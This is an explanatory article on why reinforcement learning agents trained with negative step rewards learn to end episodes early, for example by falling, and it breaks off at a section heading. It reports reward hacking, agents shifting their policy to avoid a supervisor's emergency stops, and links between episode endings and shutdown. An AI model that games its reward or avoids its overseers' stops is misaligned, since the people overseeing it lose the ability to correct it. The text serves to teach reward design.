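# Early termination in agents trained on negative rewards

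## What is an episode, and how can an agent end one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal, the reward, as it can. Designers use it to train game players, robots and language models. Much of this training happens in separate runs, called episodes, and in many tasks the program's own actions determine when an episode ends. Early termination occurs when those actions end an episode before the program has done the intended task. For example, a walking robot might fall over, or a maze runner might drop into a pit. Sometimes a fall that looks clumsy earns more total reward than continuing would. If every step brings a negative reward and no more follow once the episode ends, a program that maximises its total reward may do best by ending the episode quickly, whether or not it has done the task.

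### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in a corridor one cell wide, with a goal ten cells to its right and a drop two cells to its left. At each time step it moves left, moves right or stands still, and it receives a reward of −1 whichever it does. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal or goes over the edge, and neither ending adds any reward or penalty.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a chapter of the field's standard textbook, defines the basic terms, nearly all of which the corridor illustrates. The agent is the learner and decision maker, here the program that steers the robot. Everything outside it is the environment, including the robot's motors and wheels. The calculation of the reward also belongs to the environment, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. The state is the information the agent uses to choose its next move,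 here the number of the cell. An action is one of the choices available in that state, and the reward is the single number the agent receives after each action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "always step right" and "toss a coin between left and right" are both policies.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Often later rewards count for less, and then the return is

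G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the penalty for the third step counts 0.81 of its face value, and the penalty for the tenth about 0.39. With γ = 1 every step counts in full. The corridor sums below take γ = 1 except where another value appears.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards under a given policy. The starting cell has a value of −10 under the policy "always step right", and the cell beside the goal has a value of −1. A robot that chooses each step by tossing a coin needs twenty steps on average to reach either end, so the starting cell has a value of −20 under that policy. Many learning algorithms keep running estimates of these values and shift the policy towards actions that lead to states with higher values.

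An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until something ends it. Sutton and Barto give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. After each episode the environment resets, and the next one begins independently of how the last one ended. A robot that fell off the edge in one episode starts the next in its usual cell, undamaged and with no penalty carried over. Some tasks, such as controlling an industrial process, have no natural breaks, and Sutton and Barto call these continuing tasks.

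### Four routes to an ending

Few agents have an action that ends the episode directly, but they can usually take actions that lead, perhaps many steps later, to a state in which it ends.

Some agents have an action that ends the episode. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained models that handle both images and text on search puzzles. In one puzzle, an object lies under one of four cups, and at every turn the model either lifts a cup or submits an answer, which ends the episode. A correct answer earns a reward that shrinks with each step, and a wrong answer, or none, earns nothing. Deciding when to submit is therefore an optimal stopping problem, because another look improves the odds of a correct answer but lowers the reward for it. Before this training, the models gave 64 to 97% of their answers on one set of puzzles without enough evidence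 to determine the answer. No step carries a negative reward here, so these early answers have other causes. Sin and colleagues point out that rewarding only the final answer is also a poor way to prevent them, since a lucky guess earns as much as a supported answer.

More commonly, an episode ends because the agent completes the task, which is a goal ending. A designer who wants the agent to reach the goal quickly has good reason to penalize each step. Suppose a maze runner gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. Escaping in ten thousand steps then scores the same as escaping in ten, so the agent has no reason to get faster. A step penalty fixes this, and it also helps early in training, before the agent has found the goal. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes tests on MountainCar, a standard task in which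 a car must climb out of a valley. With a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal, every move gave the learner some information, and finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck, even in a harder version of the valley. The penalty is also safe in MountainCar because, apart from time limits, only reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent stops the penalties soonest by completing the task.

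Unlike MountainCar, the corridor can also end in failure. Failure endings are common in robotics, where designers usually prefer not to spend training time on a robot that has fallen over. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ends a simulated walker's episode if the torso drops below 0.7 metres, the torso pitches by more than 36 degrees, or the simulation breaks down numerically. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that the simulated HalfCheetah always runs for 1,000 steps, while Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid also have natural endings, so a Hopper policy can end its episode early by falling over.

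FrozenLake, a game played on a small grid, has both kinds of ending. In the rules that *PARL* (2025) gives to a language model playing the game, the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other square, including the holes, gives 0. A player that falls into a hole therefore loses only its chance of getting the 1.

The fourth way an agent can end an episode is by getting someone else to stop it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an outside observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who can stop the run. Each action changes a hidden tally, which bad driving raises and good driving can lower. The probability of a stop rises with the tally along an S-shaped curve. After a stop, the agent stays in a state with zero reward until the episode is over. The agent has no stop action, but it can cause a stop by driving badly for long enough.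 In this model every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can't gain from a stop, and it learns from the stops what the passenger dislikes. If the rewards were negative, a stop would benefit the agent by sparing it further negative rewards.

### Why an ending is worth zero

A terminal state, meaning one that ends the episode, has a value of zero by convention because no reward follows it. Sutton and Barto give an equivalent description in which an absorbing state replaces the ending. The agent never leaves this state, and every reward there is zero. The robot that walks off the edge then receives −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Its undiscounted return is −2 whether we add up the first two rewards or the whole endless series. The two sums also match with discounting, because a discounted zero is still zero.

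The value of any state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. An absorbing state leads only back to itself, so if its reward is zero, its value v must satisfy v = 0 + γv, and for any γ below 1 the only solution is v = 0. If its reward were c at each step, its value would be c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 forever has a value of −10 and a reward of +1 forever has a value of +10, while ending the episode has a value of 0, midway between them.

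Whether zero is a good result depends on the other possible results. In the corridor, every cell except the two ends has a negative value under every policy, because the robot will receive at least one more penalty from there, so zero is the highest value any state can have. Without discounting, there is no lowest value, because the total for a robot that stands still forever falls without limit. The same happens to the textbook's golfer, who loses one point per stroke and can never get out of the sand using only a putter.

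Positive rewards reverse the incentive. In pole balancing, another standard exercise, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, and one common scheme gives +1 for every step the pole stays up. Each step adds to the total, so zero, the value of ending, is the worst value possible and the agent learns to put off the end. A designer who chooses between −1 and +1 per step therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, where ending the episode ranks among the agent's options. When a task mixes positive and negative rewards, that ranking depends on their sizes. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies the same zero-value convention to an idealised general agent, treating death as a state where the reward is zero for ever.

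### Termination, truncation and shutdown

An episode can also end because it reaches a time limit, even though the task could have continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a widely used software library for training environments that calls this truncation and reports it separately from termination. An episode terminates because of the state it has reached, typically one in which the agent has succeeded or failed. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two.

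The label determines what the algorithm adds for future rewards. Suppose the corridor robot is walking right and a time limit ends the run as it arrives in the sixth cell, four steps short of the goal. To update its estimate for the fifth cell, the algorithm adds the value of what comes next to the last reward. If the cutoff is labeled truncation, the sum is −1 + (−4) = −5, which is correct. If it is labeled termination, the sum is −1 + 0 = −1, which would be correct only if the sixth cell were the goal.

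In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) measured how much an agent's behaviour depends on how the time limit is treated. They argue that if the limit is part of the task, the agent should be told how much time remains. A simulated one-legged hopper given this information learned to throw itself forward and fall just before time ran out, which gained it a little distance. If the limit only serves to divide up training, they argue that the algorithm should still count the rewards expected after the cutoff. A hopper trained this way on episodes of 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps. In a third experiment, an agent on a grid received a penalty of 1 for moving and none for standing still. When it was told the remaining time, it stayed still whenever it could not reach a goal before the limit. The corridor robot cannot avoid its penalty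 by standing still, because the penalty depends on time rather than movement.

An overseer's intervention can also be coded as either a termination or a truncation. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained simulated lunar landers under a supervisor whose only tool was an emergency stop. In one test they attached no penalty to the stop, so training should have left the lander's original policy unchanged. But when they coded each stop as a termination, the policy shifted towards avoiding stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They attributed this to the rewards that a stopped lander can no longer receive, and coded stops as truncations from then on. If those future rewards had been negative instead of positive, the same coding would have pushed the policy towards the stop.

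The end of a training episode is a different event from the shutdown of a deployed system. In training, the environment resets and the agent is back at the start within moments. When operators switch off a deployed system, it takes no further actions, and often there is no running total of rewards to interrupt. Even in a formal reinforcement learning problem, a shutdown can happen without ending an episode. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that receives a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects. If its battery runs flat, it shuts down until it is rescued, receives a reward of -3, and then carries on with a full charge. The shutdown is a step within a continuing task, and the rewards for later cans still count. The definitions alone don't determine whether a habit of ending episodes would carry over into a preference about being switched off.

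### "Hurry up"

The textbook's robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, which is meant to make it escape as fast as possible. The corridor's designer chose the same reward for the same reason. But the corridor, unlike the maze, has a second way out, which is to walk off the edge. A robot that walks to the goal scores −10, and a robot that walks off the edge scores −2. Return is the only standard used in training, so the fall counts as the better run by eight points. Nothing has malfunctioned. The designer rewarded only speed and relied on the robot's surroundings to ensure that the fastest way to finish was to succeed, but in this corridor it is faster to fall.

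## When does stopping early score better than carrying on?

In the corridor, falling scores eight points higher than walking to the goal because it takes eight fewer steps. A designer who wants the robot to choose the goal can penalize falling, reward reaching the goal or reduce the penalty for each step. A short inequality gives how large each change must be.

### The stopping inequality

Let c be the step penalty, written as a positive number, so that a reward of −1 per step means c = 1. The failure ending lies k steps away and brings a terminal penalty F. The goal lies n steps away and brings a reward G, and an agent that sets out for it arrives with probability p. To keep the sums simple, suppose that every attempt lasts n steps, successful or not, and that an attempt that misses the goal ends without further reward or penalty. Without discounting, stopping early then has a return of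 −(ck + F), and carrying on has an expected return of −(cn − pG). Stopping scores better when

ck + F < cn − pG

or, with the terms rearranged, when

c(n − k) > F + pG.

The left side is the total of the step penalties the agent avoids by stopping early. The right side is the terminal penalty it receives plus the goal reward it could have expected from carrying on.

In the corridor, c = 1, n = 10 and k = 2, so the saving is 8. With no goal reward and no terminal penalty, the right side is zero, and the robot scores better by falling. If the designer adds a penalty of 5 for falling, the fall scores −7, which is still better than the −10 for walking to the goal. The penalty lowers the robot's score without changing its choice. Walking to the goal becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 8. With a penalty of 9, for example, falling scores −11.

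A goal reward works differently, because the robot collects it only if it arrives. With G = 10 and no penalty for falling, a robot that always arrives scores 0 by walking to the goal, which is better than the −2 it would score by falling. A robot that arrives half the time averages −5 by walking, so it does better to fall. The two choices score the same when the probability of arriving is p = 0.8. Even a robot that arrives three times out of four averages −2.5 and scores better by falling. The same reward can therefore be large enough to make walking the better choice for a skilled robot but too small for a clumsy one in the same corridor.

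The assumption about failed attempts also matters. Suppose that a robot that misses the goal ends up in the drop after all, still after ten steps, and pays F there. Carrying on now costs an extra (1 − p)F on average, and stopping scores better when

c(n − k) > p(F + G).

The terminal penalty now deters stopping only to the extent that carrying on avoids it. With p = 0.5 and no goal reward, F has to exceed 16 instead of 8 for carrying on to score better. With p = 0, no terminal penalty deters the robot from stopping, because it receives F either way and fewer step penalties if it stops immediately.

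The choice also depends on the agent's position. A robot four cells to the right of the usual start is six steps from either end of the corridor, so with no terminal rewards or penalties, both ends score the same. From any cell further right, it walks to the goal. The best policy under the same reward is therefore to complete the task from some cells and abandon it from others, and a designer who tested the robot only near the goal would see nothing wrong.

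Multiplying c, F and G by the same positive number doesn't change which choice scores better, because both sides of the inequality scale equally. The result depends on how large the rewards at the endings are relative to the penalties for the steps between them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery game in which the ending rewards are relatively large. The agent moves on a grid of roads until it reaches the destination, for +50, or hits a sheep, for −50. Each step gives −1 on an ordinary road and −2 on brick. F + G is 100, so an agent that is sure to reach the destination scores better by hitting the sheep only if the sheep is more than 100 ordinary steps nearer. The grid also contains coins worth +1, which stay in place when the agent passes over them. On an ordinary road a coin only cancels the step penalty,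 so the agent can't gain reward by circling over coins forever.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor below 1, the step penalties form a geometric series. The goal reward and the terminal penalty arrive on the last step of their routes, so they carry that step's weight. Stopping scores better when

c(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) + γ^(k−1)F < c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) − γ^(n−1)pG.

With γ = 0.9 and no terminal reward or penalty, the walk to the goal scores −6.51 and the fall scores −1.90. The fall is still better, but the gap has shrunk from 8 to about 4.6 because discounting reduces the weight of the later steps in the long walk. A terminal penalty of 5.13 for falling now closes the gap, compared with 8 without discounting.

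However, discounting weakens the goal reward more than the penalty for falling. The penalty comes on the second step and keeps 90% of its weight, while the reward comes on the tenth and keeps only 39%. A guaranteed reward of 10 was ample without discounting, but with it the walk to the goal scores −2.64, still worse than falling. The designer would have to offer about 11.9 for the walk to score as well as falling. In a longer corridor, the goal reward would be discounted further, until no reward of ordinary size made much difference at the start.

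These figures are easier to understand if the discount factor is read as a chance of stopping, as in Gao's university lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021). A γ of 0.9 can stand for a 10% chance, at each step, of never reaching the next state. The discounted robot has the same expected return as an undiscounted robot whose run has a 10% chance of ending, without penalty, after each step. On a long walk, the undiscounted robot will probably avoid some of the step penalties, but it will probably never collect the reward at the far end.

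### A grid with a good exit and a bad one

The best-known worked example of the choice appears in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A robot moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square walled off. Two squares end the run, one with a reward of +1 and one, directly below it, with −1. The floor is slippery: a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other 10% of the time each. A robot that hits a wall stays where it is. Every square other than the exits gives the same reward, R, and there is no discounting. The chapter compares the best policies as R varies:

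| Reward per step (R) | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| −1.6284 or lower | Heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and accepts the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Takes a longer, safer route to +1 |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Takes no risk at all, and walks into walls to avoid slipping into −1 |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits for ever |

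Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. In the top row, according to the chapter, "life is so painful that the agent heads straight for the nearest exit". The figures are from the book's third edition and differ slightly in other editions.

The stopping inequality nearly predicts that row. The start square is five moves from the good exit (+1) and four from the bad one (−1), a difference of one step and two points. If the floor weren't slippery, the good exit would score better until the penalty per step exceeded 2. On the slippery floor, the longer route takes more than one extra step on average, and the agent sometimes slips into −1 on the way to +1, so the bad exit becomes the better choice at a lower penalty, around 1.6.

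As in the corridor, the answer varies from square to square. The corner below the bad exit is one move from −1 and four from +1, so without slips a robot there should give up once the penalty per step exceeds two thirds of a point. On the slippery floor, solving the equations lowers that threshold to about 0.45, far below the penalty at which a robot at the start should give up. Gao, who works through the same grid square by square, notes an exception in the square directly beside the bad exit, where a robot penalized slightly more than 1.6284 per step still does better on average by going for +1. By the same equations, this exception disappears once the penalty reaches about 1.65.

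The agent's behaviour changes in jumps as the step penalty c increases. A fixed policy's expected return is its average exit reward minus c times its average number of steps, which is a straight line when plotted against c. The best policy is the one with the highest line, so it changes only where two lines cross. A designer who raises c gradually to make a robot faster may therefore see no harm for a long time. The robot takes shorter and riskier routes to the good exit, and then after one more small increase it heads for the bad exit instead.

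### Why step penalties are safe with one ending

When an episode can end only at the goal, a step penalty works as the designer intends. With a penalty of 1 per step, the return is minus the number of steps, so the policy with the highest expected return reaches the goal soonest on average. Mathematicians call this a stochastic shortest-path problem, in which each step carries a penalty, chance partly determines where it leads, and the aim is to reach a terminal state with the lowest expected total penalty. The size of the penalty doesn't affect how the policies rank, so a penalty of 0.01 puts them in the same order as a penalty of 100. The agent also can't gain by avoiding the goal, because the penalties would never stop.

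MountainCar, the task of driving a car out of a valley, has this form because the car cannot reduce its penalties by making the time limit arrive sooner. Suppose a designer adds a cliff at the top of the opposite slope and ends the episode when the car drives over it. The car already has to reverse up that slope to gather speed. If the cliff is 40 steps away and the goal is 110, driving over the edge scores −40 and climbing out scores −110. The task is still a shortest-path problem, but the nearest destination is now the cliff, so a good algorithm that solves the problem correctly will drive the car over it. The next section describes a wolf-and-sheep game that went wrong in this way.

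*Making Complex Decisions* calls a policy proper if it is sure to reach a terminal state eventually, and explains that undiscounted returns are safe to use with proper policies because their totals stay finite. Among the chapter's grid-world policies, the one that runs for the −1 exit is proper, while the one for positive rewards is improper because it stays on the grid forever. Walking off the end of the corridor is also proper. The standard theory's check for proper policies would therefore catch a robot that never finishes, but not one that finishes by failing.

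A designer can sometimes remove the second ending by letting the episode continue after the robot falls. But people often add a second ending for convenience, such as a rule that stops a simulation when a robot topples, and the person who writes the rule may not think of it as part of the reward. In the inequality, such a rule sets k to the number of steps the robot needs to topple and F to zero, unless someone chooses another value for F.

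### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose that someone adds the same amount, b, to every reward, perhaps to keep the numbers in a convenient range. It seems as harmless as moving the zero on a thermometer. An episode of T steps gains b at each of them, and so its return rises by

b + γb + … + γ^(T−1)b = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

or by bT if there is no discounting. If every episode has the same length, every return rises by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays as it was. If lengths differ, a positive b favours long episodes and a negative b favours short ones.

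With b = 2, each step in the corridor brings +1 instead of −1. Walking to the goal then scores 10 and falling scores 2, but standing still earns a point per step without end, so the robot avoids both the goal and the drop. Discounting at γ = 0.9 doesn't change this, since standing still forever is worth 10, walking to the goal 6.51 and falling 1.90. Smaller additions don't help either. With b = 0.5 each step brings −0.5 and the robot still falls, and with b = 1 every step brings 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer any action. No constant makes the goal the best choice from the usual start, because a constant only rewards or punishes the length of the episode.

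Knox and colleagues describe the same reversal in a small grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If the reward per step becomes positive, every optimal policy avoids the goal. They also say the shift is safe when all possible runs from any given state have equal length, as in tasks that never end or always last a fixed number of steps.

Two exercises in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* show when the signs of rewards matter. The first uses a grid task that never ends, with positive rewards for reaching certain squares and negative ones for bumping into the edge. Only the differences between rewards matter in this task, because adding a constant b to every reward raises the value of every state by b/(1 − γ). The second uses an episodic task, running a maze. Signs matter here because the added constant does not apply to the zero rewards of the absorbing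 state that represents the ending. If it did, a finished run would gain as much as an unfinished one, and the shift would again be harmless.

Martin and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If all rewards are zero or above, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. This is because death has a value of zero, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Shifting the range of possible rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to make a self-preserving agent seek death. They call this surprising, since adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change how an agent ranks policies in the usual formal setting. Their agent differs because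 its model of the world allows some probability that no further observation or reward will arrive, and the value of that outcome stays at zero when a constant is added to the rewards.

The theorem applies only when every reward is negative. This rules out a positive reward for success, so the theorem corresponds to the inequality with G = 0 and F = 0. It doesn't cover an ordinary task with a goal worth +10, where whether stopping early scores better depends on the sizes of the rewards.

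*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a task that reduces the effect to three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. The versions differ only by this constant 2 in each reward, but the best policy is to stay until the last step when rewards are +1 and to leave immediately when they are −1. Since the agent has no task to complete in either version, an algorithm's score depends only on whether it handles the ending correctly.

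Potential-based reward shaping, a more refined way of adding to the reward, can have the same flaw. A designer gives each state a number, its potential, and at every step adds γ times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. This is meant to guide learning without changing which policy is best. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving one term for the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does, and one for the final state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that the final term can change the best policy because it depends on where the episode ends.

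If each cell's potential in the undiscounted corridor is instead minus its distance from the goal, each step towards the goal earns an extra point and each step away loses one. The walk to the goal gains 10 and scores 0, while the fall loses 2 and scores −4, so the robot chooses the goal. The leftover term has changed the best policy, this time for the better. A designer can restore the guarantee that shaping won't alter the best policy by setting the potential of every ending to zero. The fall then also gains 10 in total and scores 8, against 0 for the goal, so the original gap of eight points returns and the robot goes back to falling.

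### Penalties that come only at the end

Step penalties give an agent a reason to finish quickly, whereas a single penalty at the end, combined with discounting, gives it a reason to delay. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a version of pole balancing in which the reward is zero at every step until the pole falls, when it is −1. This penalty counts in full if the pole falls on the first step, but with γ = 0.9 it counts for less than 0.006 if the pole falls on the fiftieth. The agent therefore improves its return by delaying the fall, even if it can't prevent it. Without discounting, a fall would reduce the return by 1 whenever it happened, so an agent that was bound to drop the pole eventually would have no reason to keep it up longer.

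The design works in pole balancing because the task is to delay failure. It works less well when the designer wants the agent to finish something. If the only penalty in the corridor is a terminal one for falling, a robot that stands still forever scores zero, as does one that reaches an unrewarded goal, so the robot has no incentive to move forward. A positive reward at the goal would provide one. Discounting shrinks both rewards and penalties the later they come, so the robot would score more by arriving sooner.

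Many designs have both kinds of charge, and then the two pull against each other. Consider a robot on the cell beside the drop, with no chance of reaching the goal. If it falls now, it pays c + F. If it stands still for one step and falls on the next, it pays c now and c + F afterwards, discounted once. Waiting is better when

F(1 − γ) > γc,

that is, when the discount on a postponed penalty is worth more than the extra step penalty. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two sides are equal at F = 9. Below that figure the robot falls at once. Above it, waiting one more step is always the better choice, and the robot stands beside the edge indefinitely. Raising the terminal penalty thus stops this robot from falling but does nothing to make it useful, and the choice of a penalty that deters stopping without producing a stall is a design problem of its own.

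## How does training teach an agent to stop, and where has it been seen?

The calculations so far assume that each route's score is known, but an agent in training has to discover the scores by trial. When the corridor robot walks off the edge, its episode ends, and it receives no later signal that the penalties have stopped. It is therefore hard to see how the robot could learn that falling was the better choice.

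A robot can learn to end episodes early without experiencing what comes after an ending, because the training program does the learning and keeps running after the robot falls. The program stores the robot's policy as a set of numbers. After each episode, it records the rewards, adjusts the numbers and puts the robot back in its usual starting cell. Over a few hundred episodes, many short ones bring small penalties and many long ones bring large penalties, so the program makes the actions in the short episodes more likely. The policy doesn't need to represent the idea of an ending for this to happen.

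Evolutionary training methods show this in its simplest form. They try out several policies, keep those with the highest returns and make slightly altered copies of them for the next round. If one policy falls and scores −2 while another reaches the goal and scores −10, the method copies the one that falls. The number of copies depends only on the score, whereas in nature an animal that dies young usually leaves few descendants.

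*Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) traces reinforcement learning back to operant conditioning, the shaping of an animal's behaviour through its consequences. In one form, which psychologists call negative reinforcement, an animal learns to repeat an action that makes something unpleasant go away, as when a rat presses a lever to stop a mild shock. Ending an episode removes the step penalties in much the same way, and the agent learns to repeat the actions that led to the ending. The comparison covers only the pattern of learning. A training program compares total rewards, and the result would be the same whether or not the agent felt anything like relief.

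### A choice between two numbers

Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used learning algorithms, makes the mechanism easy to follow. For each action in each state it keeps an estimate, Q, of the return from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

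The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the step ends the episode, the target is the reward alone because there is no next state.

Suppose a task has one state and two actions, "end" and "continue", which both give a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. The target for "end" is always −1, so its estimate settles at −1. The target for "continue" also includes the discounted value of the best next action, which is to end, so its estimate settles at −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. Continuing forever would return −10, but Q-learning calculates the estimate as if the agent will take the best action from the next step on. The agent therefore only learns that ending now is better than ending one step later, which is enough to make it end at once.

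The estimates reach this order quickly. Suppose that both start at zero, that α is 0.5, and that the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, choosing "continue" if they are equal. It continues once, and the estimate for "continue" drops to −0.5. It then ends the episode, and the estimate for "end" also drops to −0.5. The estimates are now equal, so the agent continues again. This time the best next estimate is −0.5 instead of 0, so the target is −1.45 and "continue" drops to −0.975. The agent then ends five episodes in a row, which lowers "end" to −0.984, slightly below "continue". It therefore continues once more, and "continue" falls to −1.43. From then on it ends every episode on the first step.

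The estimate for "continue" stays at −1.43 instead of the correct −1.9 because the agent never tries that action again. An agent that sometimes acted at random would correct the error. The error is harmless in this task, since "end" is the better action either way. In a task with a distant goal, an agent can give up an action just as early because its estimate is too low.

The agent favors "end" only because the algorithm leaves the value of further steps out of the target after an ending. If the program labeled the ending as a truncation, the algorithm would include that value in both targets, both estimates would fall to −10, and the agent would not favor either action.

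*Self Punishment and Reward Backfill* describes a related difficulty in video games, where the reward for reaching a bad ending is usually zero. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, losing the ball therefore brings the same immediate reward as an uneventful move. The agent can still learn to avoid losing the ball from the points it misses later, but it estimates those points poorly early in training. The paper's remedy is an extra penalty at such endings. Better estimates would eventually solve the problem in Breakout without this penalty, because a player that keeps the ball in play can score more points. But when every step brings a penalty and there is nothing to gain, better estimates make the ending look more attractive.

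### Credit for whole episodes

Policy-gradient methods, another large family of algorithms, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version, the program runs a batch of episodes, compares each return with the batch average, and makes every action in an above-average episode more likely and every one in a below-average episode less likely, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose the agent in the two-action task ends the episode with probability 1/3 at each step, so that its episodes last three steps on average, and there is no discounting. A batch of four episodes lasts 1, 2, 3 and 6 steps, with returns of −1, −2, −3 and −6. Subtracting the average return of −3 gives the actions in each episode credits of +2, +1, 0 and −3. Each episode contains "end" once, so the credits for that action add up to zero. "Continue" appears once in the second episode, twice in the third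 and five times in the fourth, so its credits add up to 1 + 0 − 15 = −14. This total is negative because long episodes have below-average returns and consist mostly of "continue". The program therefore makes "continue" less likely, and "end" becomes more likely because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

A short calculation gives the same result and doesn't depend on which episodes are in the batch. If the agent ends the episode with probability q at each step, an episode lasts 1/q steps on average and the expected return is −1/q. The slope of the expected return with respect to q is 1/q², which is always positive, so raising q always improves the return and training pushes q towards 1 from any starting point. The slope is larger when episodes are longer. It is 100 at q = 0.1 and 4 at q = 0.5.

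### Why beginners stop too soon

In the two-action task, the best policy is to end immediately, and the agent learns to do this through training. Training can also lead an agent to stop early even when completing the task would earn a higher score.

Suppose the corridor's designer has added a reward of 10 at the goal. Without discounting, this makes walking straight to the goal score higher than falling. But at the beginning of training, the robot doesn't walk straight anywhere. If it moves left or right with equal probability at every step, it falls in five episodes out of six, because the drop is two cells away and the goal is ten.

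The first change training makes to the robot's behavior depends on the expected return after a step in each direction. If the robot steps right from the start and keeps choosing its direction by coin toss, it takes 27 more steps on average and reaches the goal one time in four, for an expected return from there of −24.5. If it steps left, it takes 11 more steps on average and reaches the goal one time in twelve, for about −10.2. Stepping left scores better by more than 14 points, so training makes it more likely. The goal reward would have to exceed 96 for training to favor stepping right at first. For a robot that walks straight to the goal, a reward above 8 is enough to make going right the better choice.

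From the middle of the corridor onwards, however, even a coin-tossing robot does better on average by stepping right. Once training has taught it to do so there, stepping right becomes the better choice in the next cell to the left, then in the one after that, and the correction can spread back to the start, but only if the robot visits those cells. A coin-tossing robot gets from the start to the middle in one episode out of three. A robot that steps left 60% of the time gets there in about one out of eight, and a robot that steps left 95% of the time in about one out of 130,000. As the robot learns to step left at the start, it therefore reaches the middle less often and has fewer chances to learn to step right there. The correction has to spread back to the start before those visits become too rare.

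How an algorithm stores its estimates affects whether the agent learns to stop early. If it keeps a separate number for every action in every state, and all the numbers start at zero, an untried action has a higher estimate than any action that has already brought a penalty. The agent therefore tries most of the nearby options at least once. A neural network encourages less of this exploration, because an update for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states, including ones the agent has never reached.

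A policy is a local optimum if it scores better than every small variation on it but worse than some very different policy. In the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) argues that poor local optima are much more common than clever exploits of a badly written reward. He attributes them to the balance between exploration (trying actions whose results are uncertain) and exploitation (repeating what has worked). An agent collects useless data if it explores too much and gets stuck in a poor habit if it exploits too early.

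In one of his examples, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, rewarded for its forward speed, learned to move along on its back. He guesses that the runner first found that falling forward was better than standing still, then that a hard push turned the fall into a backflip worth slightly more. By then, sliding along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. In another failed run, a simulated arm began by spinning at full speed and never stopped, because bringing it under control would have taken several exploratory actions in a row. The corridor robot faces the same obstacle, since a single exploratory step to the right loses it a point and reveals nothing about the goal.

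Neither of Irpan's agents unlearned its habit, but the HalfCheetah could still try something else in the rest of its 1,000 steps, which an agent that ends its episode can't do. If the corridor robot falls on its second step every time, a million steps of training contain half a million falls, all within two cells of the start. A person watching the training might see steady returns and short episodes and conclude that the robot has finished learning.

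### Two causes of the same behaviour

A robot may walk off an edge because falling is the best policy or because it never learned about the goal. The behavior looks the same in both cases, but the two causes need different fixes, so a designer needs some way to identify the cause.

The simplest check is to calculate by hand whether a successful run would score better than falling. In the original corridor, a successful run scores worse, so the problem is the rewards, and further training will only make the robot fall more reliably. With a reward of 10 at the goal, a successful run scores better. If the robot is able to walk to the goal but still falls, the problem is what it has experienced during training.

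A designer who can't calculate whether stopping or completing the task scores higher can start training from a policy that already completes it. Training should leave that policy roughly as it is if completing the task scores best, but will gradually undo it if stopping does. Increasing exploration also helps distinguish a reward that favors stopping from a failure to discover how to complete the task. The result is less clear, though, because an agent that still stops early after much more exploration may just need even more.

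Whether falling is a robot's best policy or only a local optimum can depend on its motors. With a goal reward of 10, trying to reach the goal is better than falling only if the robot arrives more than four times out of five. If poor motors keep it below that rate however long it trains, falling is its best policy. If a designer then installs the same policy in a machine with better motors, it can become a local optimum.

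Irpan reserves the term "reward hacking" for unexpected behaviour that earns more reward than the designer's intended solution. The original corridor robot fits that definition because it earns more by falling than by walking. If the reward at the goal is large enough that walking would earn more, a robot that still falls is not reward hacking in Irpan's sense.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

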